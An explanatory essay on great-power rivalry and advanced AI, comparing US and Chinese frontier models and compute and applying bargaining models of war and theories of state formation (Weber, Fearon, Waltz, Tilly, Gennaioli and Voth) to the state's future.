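# Great-power rivalry and the future of the state under advanced AI

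## What a state is, and how the great powers stand in AI

Great-power rivalry is the competition for security, wealth and influence among the few states strong enough to shape the whole international system. It eased when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 and returned over the past dozen years, above all between the United States and China. These two countries also lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and companies in both are working towards advanced AI, meaning systems that could do most of the cognitive work that people do, or more. Forecasters disagree about what rivalry and advanced AI together will do to states. Some expect governments to become stronger than ever. Others expect governments to lose power to companies and armed groups, or all but one or two states to lose their independence. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because people who predict the decline of the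 state often mean different things by it.

### The state and its possible losses

The usual definition of a state comes from *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture the German sociologist Max Weber gave in Munich in 1919. Weber defined a state as a group of people who successfully claim a monopoly on legitimate violence inside a particular territory. He defined it by this means, which is specific to states, rather than by its purposes.

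Robbers and bodyguards use force too, but Weber held that in modern times other people and institutions have a right to use it only so far as the state permits. A licensed security firm therefore leaves the state's monopoly intact, but a militia that answers to nobody breaks it. The state's claim to the monopoly must also succeed, which rules out a government in exile. Weber thought the monopoly was fairly recent, because kin groups and many other bodies used force as a matter of course in earlier times, so it could also end.

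To keep passing Weber's test, a state needs force, revenue, administration and consent. Soldiers and police provide the force, and revenue pays them. Administration is the work of the offices that record who lives where and what they owe. Consent is necessary because no government has enough police to coerce everyone at once, so most people must obey most of the time without a threat. Until now all four have required the cooperation of many people, which is the basic reason why machines that can replace human workers matter to the future of the state.

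State capacity is a government's ability to tax, police, defend and administer its territory. Sovereignty is a state's ability to make its own decisions without another power's permission, and also its legal standing as an independent state. A country can have a lot of one and little of the other, so each mention of "decline" needs to specify which is declining.

Somalia lost its capacity to govern after Mohamed Siad Barre's government fell in January 1991. For years no central authority could tax or police the country, yet it remained a member of the United Nations and kept its recognized borders. Czechoslovakia lost its independence in August 1968, when Soviet-led troops invaded to stop its government's reforms. It had a working army, police and tax system, and the same offices went on running the country afterwards along lines that Moscow would accept. Poland ceased to exist as a state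 after Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it in 1772, 1793 and 1795, and no independent Polish state returned until 1918. Weakness doesn't fully explain the partitions, because Russia invaded in 1792 partly to undo a constitution, adopted the year before, that would have strengthened the Polish government.

A state can also change its character without declining in any of these ways. If a government kept its army, revenue and independence but came to depend less on its people's work and taxes, it might become less accountable to them. It would be as much a state as before by Weber's test, but its citizens might still consider this the worst outcome.

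### The return of rivalry

Relations among the major powers were unusually quiet in the decades after 1991. Wars continued in places such as Yugoslavia, Central Africa and Iraq, but they did not set great powers against each other. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and Western companies moved much of their manufacturing there. *The Two Empires of AI*, an early 2026 essay by Tugendhat, a former British security minister, and Ahlberg, the founder of a cyber-intelligence company, describes a bargain in which states accepted dependence on one another in exchange for access to markets. Many writers of the 1990s expected states to shrink in such a world.

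Three developments ended the quiet among the great powers. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, backed a war in the country's east and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. The United States and China began to treat each other as chief competitors, and the 2017 American national security strategy put this in writing. Governments also began to use trade and technology as weapons. The United States put tariffs on Chinese goods from 2018, and in October 2022 it banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machinery for making them. Western governments froze the Russian central bank's reserves. China restricted exports of gallium, germanium and later rare earths, which foreign electronics and arms makers need.

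Tugendhat and Ahlberg date the break to the early 2020s, when the pandemic exposed how fragile long supply chains were, though Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 suggests an earlier start. Tugendhat and Ahlberg also count the end of Nicolás Maduro's rule in Venezuela and American threats to Iran among the signs of a "new imperial age", so they do not attribute the change only to Russia and China.

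In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues expected the contest over AI to intensify within this wider competition. Events in July 2026 fit that expectation. After a run of strong Chinese model releases, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported new threats from the Trump administration and accusations of intellectual property theft.

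### Who builds the strongest models

Russia is usually considered a great power because of its nuclear arsenal. But only the United States and China are great powers in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, and the United States is ahead.

At the end of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led all public models with 65 points on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that scores AI models across many tests. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, had 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* placed OpenAI, Google and other Western developers between the two. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 had also been American.

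Researchers usually measure the gap by how many months ago the best American model performed as well as the best Chinese one does today. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over those three years, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

For part of 2026 that gap seemed to be closing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 debuted in third place worldwide in July. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek report, described it as practically matching Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. By mid-September, newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

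Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters so anyone with the hardware can run them. American developers keep the weights of their strongest models private. Estimates of how far the open-weight models lag range from about four months to about nine. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for the start of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a similar figure from the software organisation Mozilla in September. The nine-month figure, which Tom's Hardware published in late November, is less certain. It is a projection that assumes American companies succeed in keeping their models' outputs away from Chinese developers, and Artificial Analysis had just changed its scoring in a way that lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat. Still, most of the autumn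 evidence suggests the gap has widened again.

The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the test. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private CAISI test, in which a model must rewrite a software tool in another programming language, GLM-5.2 passed 41.7 percent of the hidden checks and GPT-5.5 passed 78. Well-known public tests can no longer separate strong models, because all of them score near the top and the questions may have been in their training data. Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 came close to Anthropic's best public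 models at coding did not hold up on the private test.

Epoch AI separately reached a verdict similar to CAISI's, which a sceptic might discount because CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, the agency that administers the chip controls. In October, Epoch AI put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the private frontier on hacking skills. CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute also tested Kimi K3 together. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the latest frontier models in the same month that general rankings had it third.

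Some of the Chinese models' performance may come from distilling American ones, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On September 8, three US security agencies said that Chinese developers had done this deliberately and on a large scale. Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on it. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, is struck by how little evaluations affect the mood in Washington. They have kept finding Chinese models months behind, while people there have kept describing China as catching up.

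A lag of some months may not matter much for everyday work. Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build the same online coffee shop, and most of the sites worked fully. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99, Kimi K3 $11.91 and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba $4.08. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, which they run on local servers. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Some American models are also cheap, and OpenAI's budget model cost $4.35 in the Bloomberg test.

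### Who controls the chips

The American lead is far larger in compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia, the American company that dominates chip design, will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, and China's Huawei about 1.5 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Its output will be equivalent to about 23 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and Huawei's to about 880,000, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute.

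American export controls explain much of this. An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the die from sitting idle. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Its best process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the process behind Nvidia's newest chips. High-bandwidth memory is even scarcer. Chinese firms make too little of it, and Huawei has been relying on stockpiles of foreign memory, smuggled parts and slower substitutes. Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips together, with 384 in one system versus 72 in a comparable Nvidia rack.

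China has other sources of compute. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia, which Washington moved to restrict this autumn. Yet Washington also decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip stronger than the H100. Researchers quoted in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest from a Washington think tank, regard this as a threat to a key American advantage. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on American policy, which has both tightened and loosened within a year. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this does little to narrow the gap for now. Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity and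 that spare power can't substitute for missing chips.

American control is also vulnerable. TSMC, a company in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Beijing claims Taiwan as Chinese territory. A crisis there would hurt both sides, but Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip supply shock as America's. American companies, rather than the US government, own the hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

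### Where this leaves everyone else

A middle power is a state with a sizeable economy and real influence that does not build the most capable AI models itself. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea are examples. Dror Poleg charted Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026 and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. Germany, Japan and France used to be leaders in supercomputing, but by May 2025 Epoch AI described their part in AI computing clusters as marginal.

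Tugendhat and Ahlberg explain this by three requirements: some of the few people able to build frontier models, vast amounts of energy, and investors who can wait years for a return. The Gulf states have money and energy but few of the people. Britain has the people but not enough energy or patient investment, and it sold DeepMind, its best-known AI company, to Google in 2014. Continental Europe should have all three but keeps losing its researchers to American-owned firms. Russia has energy, but its talent and capital leave.

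By their strict standard, a state is sovereign in AI only if it can build, run and secure such systems without outside permission or dependence. No state meets this standard if it is read literally. The United States depends on a factory in Taiwan, and China on foreign memory and smuggled processors. Several middle powers hold parts of the supply chain that the two leaders need. South Korean firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced circuit-printing machines. But a country that holds one part of the supply chain is still far from able to build a frontier model.

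Open-weight models can partly reduce the rest of the world's dependence on foreign AI companies, since a government can download one and run it where no foreign company can switch it off. This option may not last, as Alibaba kept its newest large model, Qwen 4, closed, and the US government has considered banning Chinese models in the United States. Hardware is a further limit. An Alibaba model small enough to run on a personal computer scores 20 on the index where Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, and the best open-weight models need a data centre. A ministry that adopts a Chinese model to avoid depending on American companies will probably still run it on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made.

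## Why rivalry may make the state's future unpredictable

Rivalry may make it harder to predict what advanced AI will do to the state, because each government has to act on a guess about the other. If a single government ruled the world, a forecaster could make a fair attempt. Machines that do most cognitive work would reduce the number of people whose cooperation the government needs, and the forecaster could work out the consequences for taxes, policing and accountability from there. With two competing governments, the same machines could lead to an arms race, a war over Taiwan or a truce, and a country such as South Korea might keep its independence in one of these cases and lose it in another.

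Some people think rivalry makes the state's future unpredictable because, even if technology pushes states in some direction, rivalry adds choices and accidents big enough to send them somewhere else. Most accidents in history probably cancel out, so this argument has to explain why these wouldn't.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the effects of advanced AI on international relations as very hard to predict, because uncertainty about the technology interacts with uncertainty about how societies will respond to it. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) expects AI to redistribute economic and military power and intensify competition between states.

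Rivalry could give chance events lasting effects on the state for four main reasons. A few leaders make the important decisions and can reverse them, rivals can't measure each other's AI reliably, an expected shift in power can make war look better than waiting, and early results may be hard to undo.

### A few leaders who can change their minds

In the AI contest, a handful of officials decide whether Nvidia may sell a chip to China or whether a navy blockades Taiwan, so one person's change of mind can matter far more than it does among millions of taxpayers, whose average behaviour is fairly steady. Officials can also reverse themselves quickly, as when the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026 and allowed them back less than three weeks later.

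Reversals make promises less believable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, considered how the United States could reassure rivals who feared that AI would give it a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all of them together. The usual advice is to send a costly signal, which is an action that a government with bad intentions wouldn't find worthwhile. But the theory behind this advice assumes that a government's intentions stay fixed. Patell and Guest object that intentions change as new people take office and current officials revise their aims, which they call type shift. Chinese leaders who fully believed an American president's assurances would still have to worry about the next president, and about how any president would behave with more power than anyone has held before. Penalties for breaking a promise may also be less of a deterrent, because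 one that looks severe today might look trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

Real rivals may need less reassurance than this implies. Beijing may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that an American government would use it to destroy China. It may also expect to catch up. Patell and Guest think such doubts make even a modest promise useful, since it only has to keep the rival from going to war.

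### Rivals who cannot count each other's AI

Steps that one state takes for its own safety can make other states less safe and lead them to respond in kind. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In its best-known analysis, published in 1978, Robert Jervis emphasised that states that can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones tend to assume the worst. AI makes the two hard to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws in software can be used both to fix a country's own networks and to break into someone else's.

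Sarah Kreps applied this argument to AI in her chapter of the volume she wrote with colleagues. The nuclear powers could count each other's missiles, but outsiders have trouble assessing the datasets, private code and computing clusters behind progress in AI. Miles Brundage, in another chapter, thinks governments can at least estimate how much compute a rival has, because the best chips come from a few factories and large data centres are hard to hide. It is much harder to find out who is really using a data centre, whether the work is military, and how much a rival's algorithms get out of each chip.

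Even estimates of compute are rough, because the number of chips smuggled into China is very uncertain. Tests of finished models can also mislead. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, for example, compared much better with its American rivals on a public test than on a private one.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed how misjudgements of this kind can lead to fighting. War destroys things of value, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, and Fearon asks why they sometimes fail to reach it. Suppose two states dispute something worth 10, and each would lose 1 by going to war. If they agree that each has an even chance of winning, each expects 4 from war, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 4.

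In 1904 Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Suppose the stakes were worth 10, "almost certainly" meant nine chances in ten, and each side would lose 1 by fighting. Russia then expected 8 from war and Japan expected 4. Those add up to 12, so no division of the 10 could satisfy both. Russia refused to make real concessions and Japan attacked.

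Japan knew more than Russia about the strength of both armies, but it couldn't correct Russia's mistake by saying so. The Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. Governments with powerful AI would face the same difficulty. To prove it could break into a rival's command networks, a government would have to reveal the weaknesses it had found, and the rival would then fix them. Governments may not even know their own strength. According to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a military AI that outperforms people on average could still have blind spots that an adversary learns to exploit.

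Rivals can also be wrong about who is competing and how hard. Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI first. Yet Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not so far appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. If they are right, American leaders' efforts to get there first could provoke China into racing.

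Researchers disagree about whether ignorance makes war more likely. Kreps thinks it does. She considers the uncertain period before advanced AI arrives the most dangerous, and concludes that faster and more open development might be safer. Brundage expects faster development to cause crises too, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr thinks intelligence about a rival's AI progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, and he sees no obvious threshold at which a government would start one. This seems right about a deliberate attack in peacetime, since few leaders would start a war over an estimate they distrusted. It is less reassuring about a crisis, when leaders have to act on some estimate, even a poor one. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced after a US-China summit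 in September 2026 could help.

### Attacking before the rival grows stronger

Fearon, and a decade later Powell in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that two states can go to war even with perfect information about each other's strength and intentions. This can happen when power is about to shift. A declining state might accept a fair division today, but the rising state can't bind itself to respect that division once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning, which is called preventive war.

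Suppose the disputed prize, such as influence over a region, is worth 1 in each period. Both states value next period's prize at 0.9 of this period's, the one after that at 0.81, and so on, so the whole stream is worth 10. If they go to war, the winner gets the whole stream and each side loses 1 from the fighting. If the declining state has an even chance of winning today, fighting now is worth 4 to it, which is half of the 10 less the 1 it loses.

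The value of waiting depends on *p*, the rising state's chance of winning a war next period. This period, the rising state can offer the entire prize, which is worth 1. From next period on it could get 10*p* − 1 by fighting, so nobody would believe its promise to settle for less. The most it can credibly leave to the declining state is 10 − (10*p* − 1), which equals 10(1 − *p*) + 1. That payoff starts a period later and so counts at 0.9. At best, then, the declining state gets this much by waiting:

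1 + 0.9 × (10(1 − *p*) + 1)

If *p* is 0.7, this comes to 4.6, and waiting is better than fighting. If *p* is 0.8, it comes to 3.7, and even the most generous believable offer can't prevent war. The switch from peace to war happens at about *p* = 0.77. Suppose the true figure is 0.74 but the declining state's intelligence service estimates it at 0.80. The government then starts a war that an accurate estimate would have prevented. To get *p* right, it has to estimate the rival's future AI, which is even harder to judge than its present AI.

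Powell derived this upper limit on what a rising state can credibly offer. Fearon assumed that the rising state dictates terms as soon as it is stronger, leaving the declining state only what it could get by fighting at that point. Under that assumption, peace breaks down much earlier, at about *p* = 0.57.

| Rival's chance of winning next period | Waiting, if the rival is as generous as it can credibly be | Waiting, if the rival dictates terms | Fighting now |
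|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 4 |

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the rival's chance of winning rises to 0.8 over two periods, passing through 0.65, the rival can hand over the whole prize twice, so waiting is worth up to 4.3 and peace is possible. Some researchers expect AI systems to speed up their own improvement so much that power would shift within months, which would leave little time for such transfers.

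China would be the declining power if the American lead began to grow quickly, and the United States would be if China were about to catch up. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) compared three scenarios and rated the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one.

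Fearon argues that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not necessarily because it expects an invasion. In July 1914 German leaders were willing to risk war partly because Russia's army was growing fast, and a stronger Russia could have got its way in the Balkans without attacking Germany. But Fearon does not think this fear caused the First World War by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia, and their fear of decline made them more willing to gamble that it would.

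Nuclear weapons make war far more costly. If war costs each side 2 instead of 1, the tipping point with a generous rival rises from 0.77 to 0.98. Above a cost of about 2.1, no shift in power is large enough to make war worthwhile, and above 4 this holds even if the rival dictates terms.

Fearon returned to the subject thirty years later, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by much stronger countries, so he doubts that an AI lead would let one nuclear state conquer another. He compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run more risk prevails, rather than a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. This makes conquest unlikely but does little to make crises easier to predict.

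A government also has options short of nuclear war, such as sabotaging a rival's data centre and accepting a one-in-ten risk of escalation. If a nuclear war would mean a loss of 10, equal to the whole value of the prize, the expected loss is only 1, as in the original example. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it, and they think cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme. They also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the 2025 volume, adds that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, so a government could still attack out of fear of a first strike that is actually impossible.

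Estimates of the danger vary widely. Oscar Delaney applies both of Fearon's explanations to AI in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* and considers the risk of war significant, especially because of the problem of keeping promises. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate seems better supported for an all-out attack by the United States or China on the other, mainly because nuclear war would be so destructive. The risk that limited sabotage escalates is harder to dismiss.

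### Early outcomes that last

The effects of a war or a policy mistake might grow over time instead of fading, which would make the long-term future harder to forecast. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie describe how this could happen. An early lead in AI could help a country build better AI sooner and advance faster in other technologies, and rivals might be unable to catch up while that growth continued. Countries' positions in a single year, which might depend on one export decision or theft, could then determine their positions for decades.

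Suppose the American lead stays at its recent average of seven months. If AI capability, on some fixed scale, doubles every year in both countries, the leader will be about 1.5 times as capable as its rival. If capability grows tenfold every year, the leader will be nearly four times as capable. In both cases the rival reaches any given level seven months later. To leave its rival behind for good, the leader would have to lengthen its lead in months or use its temporary advantage to do something irreversible.

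So far, the gap between the leader and its rivals has both narrowed and widened, with little sign of a lead that keeps growing. Distillation helps laggards catch up, and Rendall and colleagues note an argument that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. But political results can last much longer than technical leads. The partition of Poland, for example, outlasted several changes in the European balance of power.

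### Waltz's case for predictability

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz reached nearly the opposite conclusion about competition. He argued that states have to look after themselves because no higher authority protects them. States that ignore what works for their rivals suffer for it, and others copy the successful ones, much as firms copy a competitor's production methods.

If Waltz's theory is right, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, states with different regimes and cultures should have more practices in common than their differences would suggest, and governments should adopt their rivals' methods even when these conflict with their own ideology. Revolutionary governments are a good test. In December 1917 the Bolsheviks abolished military ranks and let soldiers elect their commanders. Within a year, during a civil war, they were conscripting soldiers,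 appointing commanders and employing thousands of the tsar's former officers.

If this holds for AI, a forecaster can focus less on who will lead China or the United States in 2035 and more on which uses of AI make a state effective. Some recent evidence fits this view. Donald Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods outlasted his first term, and Joe Biden's chip controls survived Trump's return, though in a looser form. The two countries have also moved closer to each other's practices on open-weight models. The American government endorsed such models in July 2025, while China's Alibaba has begun to close its own.

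Waltz also expected a world with two great powers to be more stable than one with several. Waltz (2000) explained that competition among many powers is more complicated because their relative strength is more uncertain. When there are only two, each has one main rival to watch and relies mostly on its own resources. Two great powers now compete in frontier AI.

The bargaining model is a problem for this argument because its only two states know each other's strength exactly and can still go to war. Having a single rival may reduce misjudgement, but it doesn't help a rising state keep its promises. The Cold War can't settle the matter either, since it is one case and nuclear weapons may explain why the superpowers never fought each other directly. Kreps also points to the repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, which she attributes to deep uncertainty on both sides.

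Imitation can explain what surviving states look like, but not which states survive. Copying what works can provoke a rival. When Poland tried to strengthen its government, as its neighbours had already done, Russia invaded partly for that reason. Copying also takes time, because governments have to see a practice succeed first, and AI may change too fast for that.

### What each side would have to show

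Waltz's theory concerns general patterns, so a few surprising events wouldn't refute it. Those who think rivalry makes the state's future unpredictable would have to show that particular choices changed something lasting, such as which countries stayed independent or whether governments went on depending on their citizens. A policy that officials reverse within weeks doesn't qualify. A new leader who ended the US-China rivalry, rather than adjusting its terms, would be much better evidence, and so would an American lead in AI, measured in months, that grew year after year. If they cite the risk of preventive war, they would have to show that leaders expect a shift in power sudden enough to outweigh the losses from fighting. Studies that find forecasts inaccurate a few years ahead wouldn't prove the case alone, because the inaccuracy may come partly from bad methods.

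Waltz's defenders would have to show that countries with very different governments are becoming more alike in how they use AI in their armies and tax offices and how they control AI companies, and that this lasts when leaders change. They would also need technical leads to keep eroding, so that the effects of early chance events cancel out. Even then, convergence between the United States and China would be weak evidence about the middle powers, whose independence could depend on how a single crisis between those two countries ended.

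## The view that rivalry strengthens states

Waltz expected competition to make states resemble one another. Charles Tilly, an American sociologist who studied how European states formed, thought that centuries of war had made them strong. People who expect rivalry over AI to increase state capacity usually start from Tilly's work. But in his account, the strong states grew partly by absorbing weaker ones.

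### How war built tax offices

Medieval kings paid for little in war beyond stone castles, because lords owed them military service in return for land and towns supplied militias, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018), a summary of two histories of the period. By the middle of the fifteenth century, cannon could knock those castles down. Engineers responded with thick fortifications of earth and brick, which cost enormous sums, and rulers began to train and pay soldiers all year round.

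Tilly's argument starts from this rise in cost. Kings now needed more cash for war than their own estates could provide, so they had to tax. Collecting taxes from unwilling people took officials who knew who owned what, and courts and soldiers to enforce payment. With these officials, a ruler could raise a bigger army, win territory and tax that too. Rulers who couldn't raise the money lost their wars, and their neighbours absorbed their land.

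After conquering Silesia from Austria in 1740, Prussia replaced the region's tax farmers, private contractors who collected taxes for a profit, with salaried officials. It also suppressed the regional assembly. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) reports that annual tax revenue there more than doubled.

Rulers did not have to mean well for rivalry to strengthen their states. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared them to gangsters running protection rackets, with the advantage that people considered their demands legitimate. Rulers charged their subjects for protection from dangers that the rulers' own wars had often created.

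The best-known measure of the result is the fall in the number of European states. Theopolis Institute's *State-formation* (2011), an essay on an earlier book of Tilly's, gives five hundred independent political units in 1500 and "twenty-something" four centuries later. The starting figure depends on the definition of a state. Merchants and Mechanics puts the number between 80 and 500 in 1490, and at about 30 in 1890. Germany alone had 69 free cities, and it isn't obvious whether a city that ran its own affairs but acknowledged an emperor was a state. Even on the lowest count, more than half of Europe's states disappeared. The average population of a state rose from about 300,000 to 7.7 million.

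The strongest version of the thesis is hard to reconcile with the timing of state formation, and war probably enlarged states more than it created them. England had a royal audit office, royal courts and a central secretariat by 1200, well before gunpowder. These offices grew out of the need to check the accounts of the king's scattered lands and to settle property disputes. They kept the government running smoothly under Richard I, who spent only a few months of his ten-year reign in the country. War mattered more from the start in France, where Philip Augustus conquered Normandy and its neighbours soon after 1200 and had to send officials from Paris to run them.

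### When money decides wars

Tilly's theory has more trouble explaining why people in many places, such as medieval Europe and precolonial Bali, fought constantly without building strong states. The economists Gennaioli and Voth argue that whether war builds strong states depends on how much money helps to win it.

Their model has two rulers, each of whom decides how much of the country to bring under central tax collection. Doing so raises revenue, but the ruler has to buy off or fight the local nobles who have been keeping the taxes. The more divided the country, the more this costs. If war comes, both rulers spend their first period's revenue on their armies, and the winner takes both countries' revenue in the second period. In the simplest version, a ruler's chance of winning is:

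½ + *m* × (own revenue − rival's revenue)

The number *m* measures how much money matters. If it is zero, every war is a coin toss. Let *w* be the probability of war, *c* the cost of centralising, *R* the ruler's revenue per period, *S* the rival's revenue and *p* the ruler's chance of winning. The ruler then chooses *R* to make this as large as possible:

(1 − *w*) × 2*R* + *w* × *p* × (*R* + *S*) − *cR*²

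The solution is *R* = (1 − ¾*w*) / (*c* − *mw*). Without war, *R* would be 1/*c*, so the threat of war raises revenue only if *m* is greater than ¾*c*.

The threat of war has two opposite effects on a ruler's incentive to build up the tax system. It discourages investment because a conqueror would capture the extra revenue, but it also encourages investment because that revenue improves the ruler's odds of winning. When money matters little to the outcome of a war, the discouraging effect is larger, and war makes states weaker than they would be in peace.

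Suppose the probability of war is one half, and *c* is 1 in a cohesive state and 1.2 in a divided one.

| How much money matters (*m*) | Cohesive state's revenue | Divided state's revenue | Cohesive state's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat of war | 1.00 | 0.83 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 59% |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 71% |
| 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.89 | 86% |

At 0.5, the threat of war weakens both states. At 0.8, it strengthens the cohesive state and weakens the divided one. At 1.0, both are stronger than they would be in peace, as Tilly would expect, but the cohesive state now raises 40 percent more than its rival instead of 20 percent more.

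In this version, the divided state's revenue still rises as money becomes more important. Gennaioli and Voth then suppose that it also gets less fighting power than its rival from the same revenue. If the gap is big enough, the divided state's ruler taxes less as money becomes more important.

The model also implies that the poorer ruler attacks when money matters little in war, because it has a decent chance of seizing a richer country's revenue, and that the richer ruler attacks when money matters a lot.

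### The evidence from early modern battles

Gennaioli and Voth tested whether states with more revenue won more battles, using 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650 the richer side won less than half the time, and a larger revenue advantage didn't help. After 1650 the richer side won consistently more often, and its chance of winning rose with its revenue advantage. Over the whole period, a one-standard-deviation increase in the revenue advantage raised the richer side's chance of victory from 54.5 to 62.8 percent.

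The change around 1650 is less certain than the overall effect. The comparison uses only 38 battles before 1650 and 215 after. The estimated effect of money is 0.45 in the early period and 0.62 in the later one, but the margins of error are so wide that the two could easily be equal. Gennaioli and Voth call the later estimate highly significant, although it meets only the loosest conventional threshold.

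They then looked at taxes in 17 states, dividing revenue per head by the daily wage in each state's towns. In England the tax burden rose from 1.5 days' wages in 1500 to 15.5 by the 1780s. In the Ottoman Empire it fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Poland's government took in half as much as England's in 1500 and a twentieth as much in 1780, shortly before its neighbours finished dividing the country.

Gennaioli and Voth measured internal division by combining a state's area, its ethnic mix and the number of separate states on its territory in 1300. They counted how often the tax burden fell from one half-century to the next. Before 1650 it never fell in cohesive states, and it fell in an eighth of cases in divided ones. After 1650 it fell in an eighth of cases in cohesive states and a third in divided ones. As money became more important in war, revenue also rose about two and a half times as much in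 cohesive states as in divided ones.

These results rest on 53 observations, so a few cases could change them. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the correlations fit the theory, not proving that war caused the divergence. The correlations do fit, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that war strengthens every state that survives it.

### If compute took the place of money

The resources that decide wars have changed before. Gennaioli and Voth note that after the French Revolution armies depended on mass conscription, which required political institutions that earlier kings had not needed. Compute might be next, since a country with more of it could run more AI agents to find software flaws, guide weapons and plan operations. If compute decided conflicts the way money did after 1650, the gap between strong and weak states should widen, and rivalry would strengthen only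 a few states.

Cohesion would matter as well as wealth. Groups that can obstruct a national AI programme, such as a town that refuses a data centre or a ministry that won't share its records, now play the role the nobles did. A government can reduce their resistance by giving them a share of the gains. In an extension of the model, rulers did this by granting assemblies some control over revenue, and cohesive states under threat were the most likely to do so.

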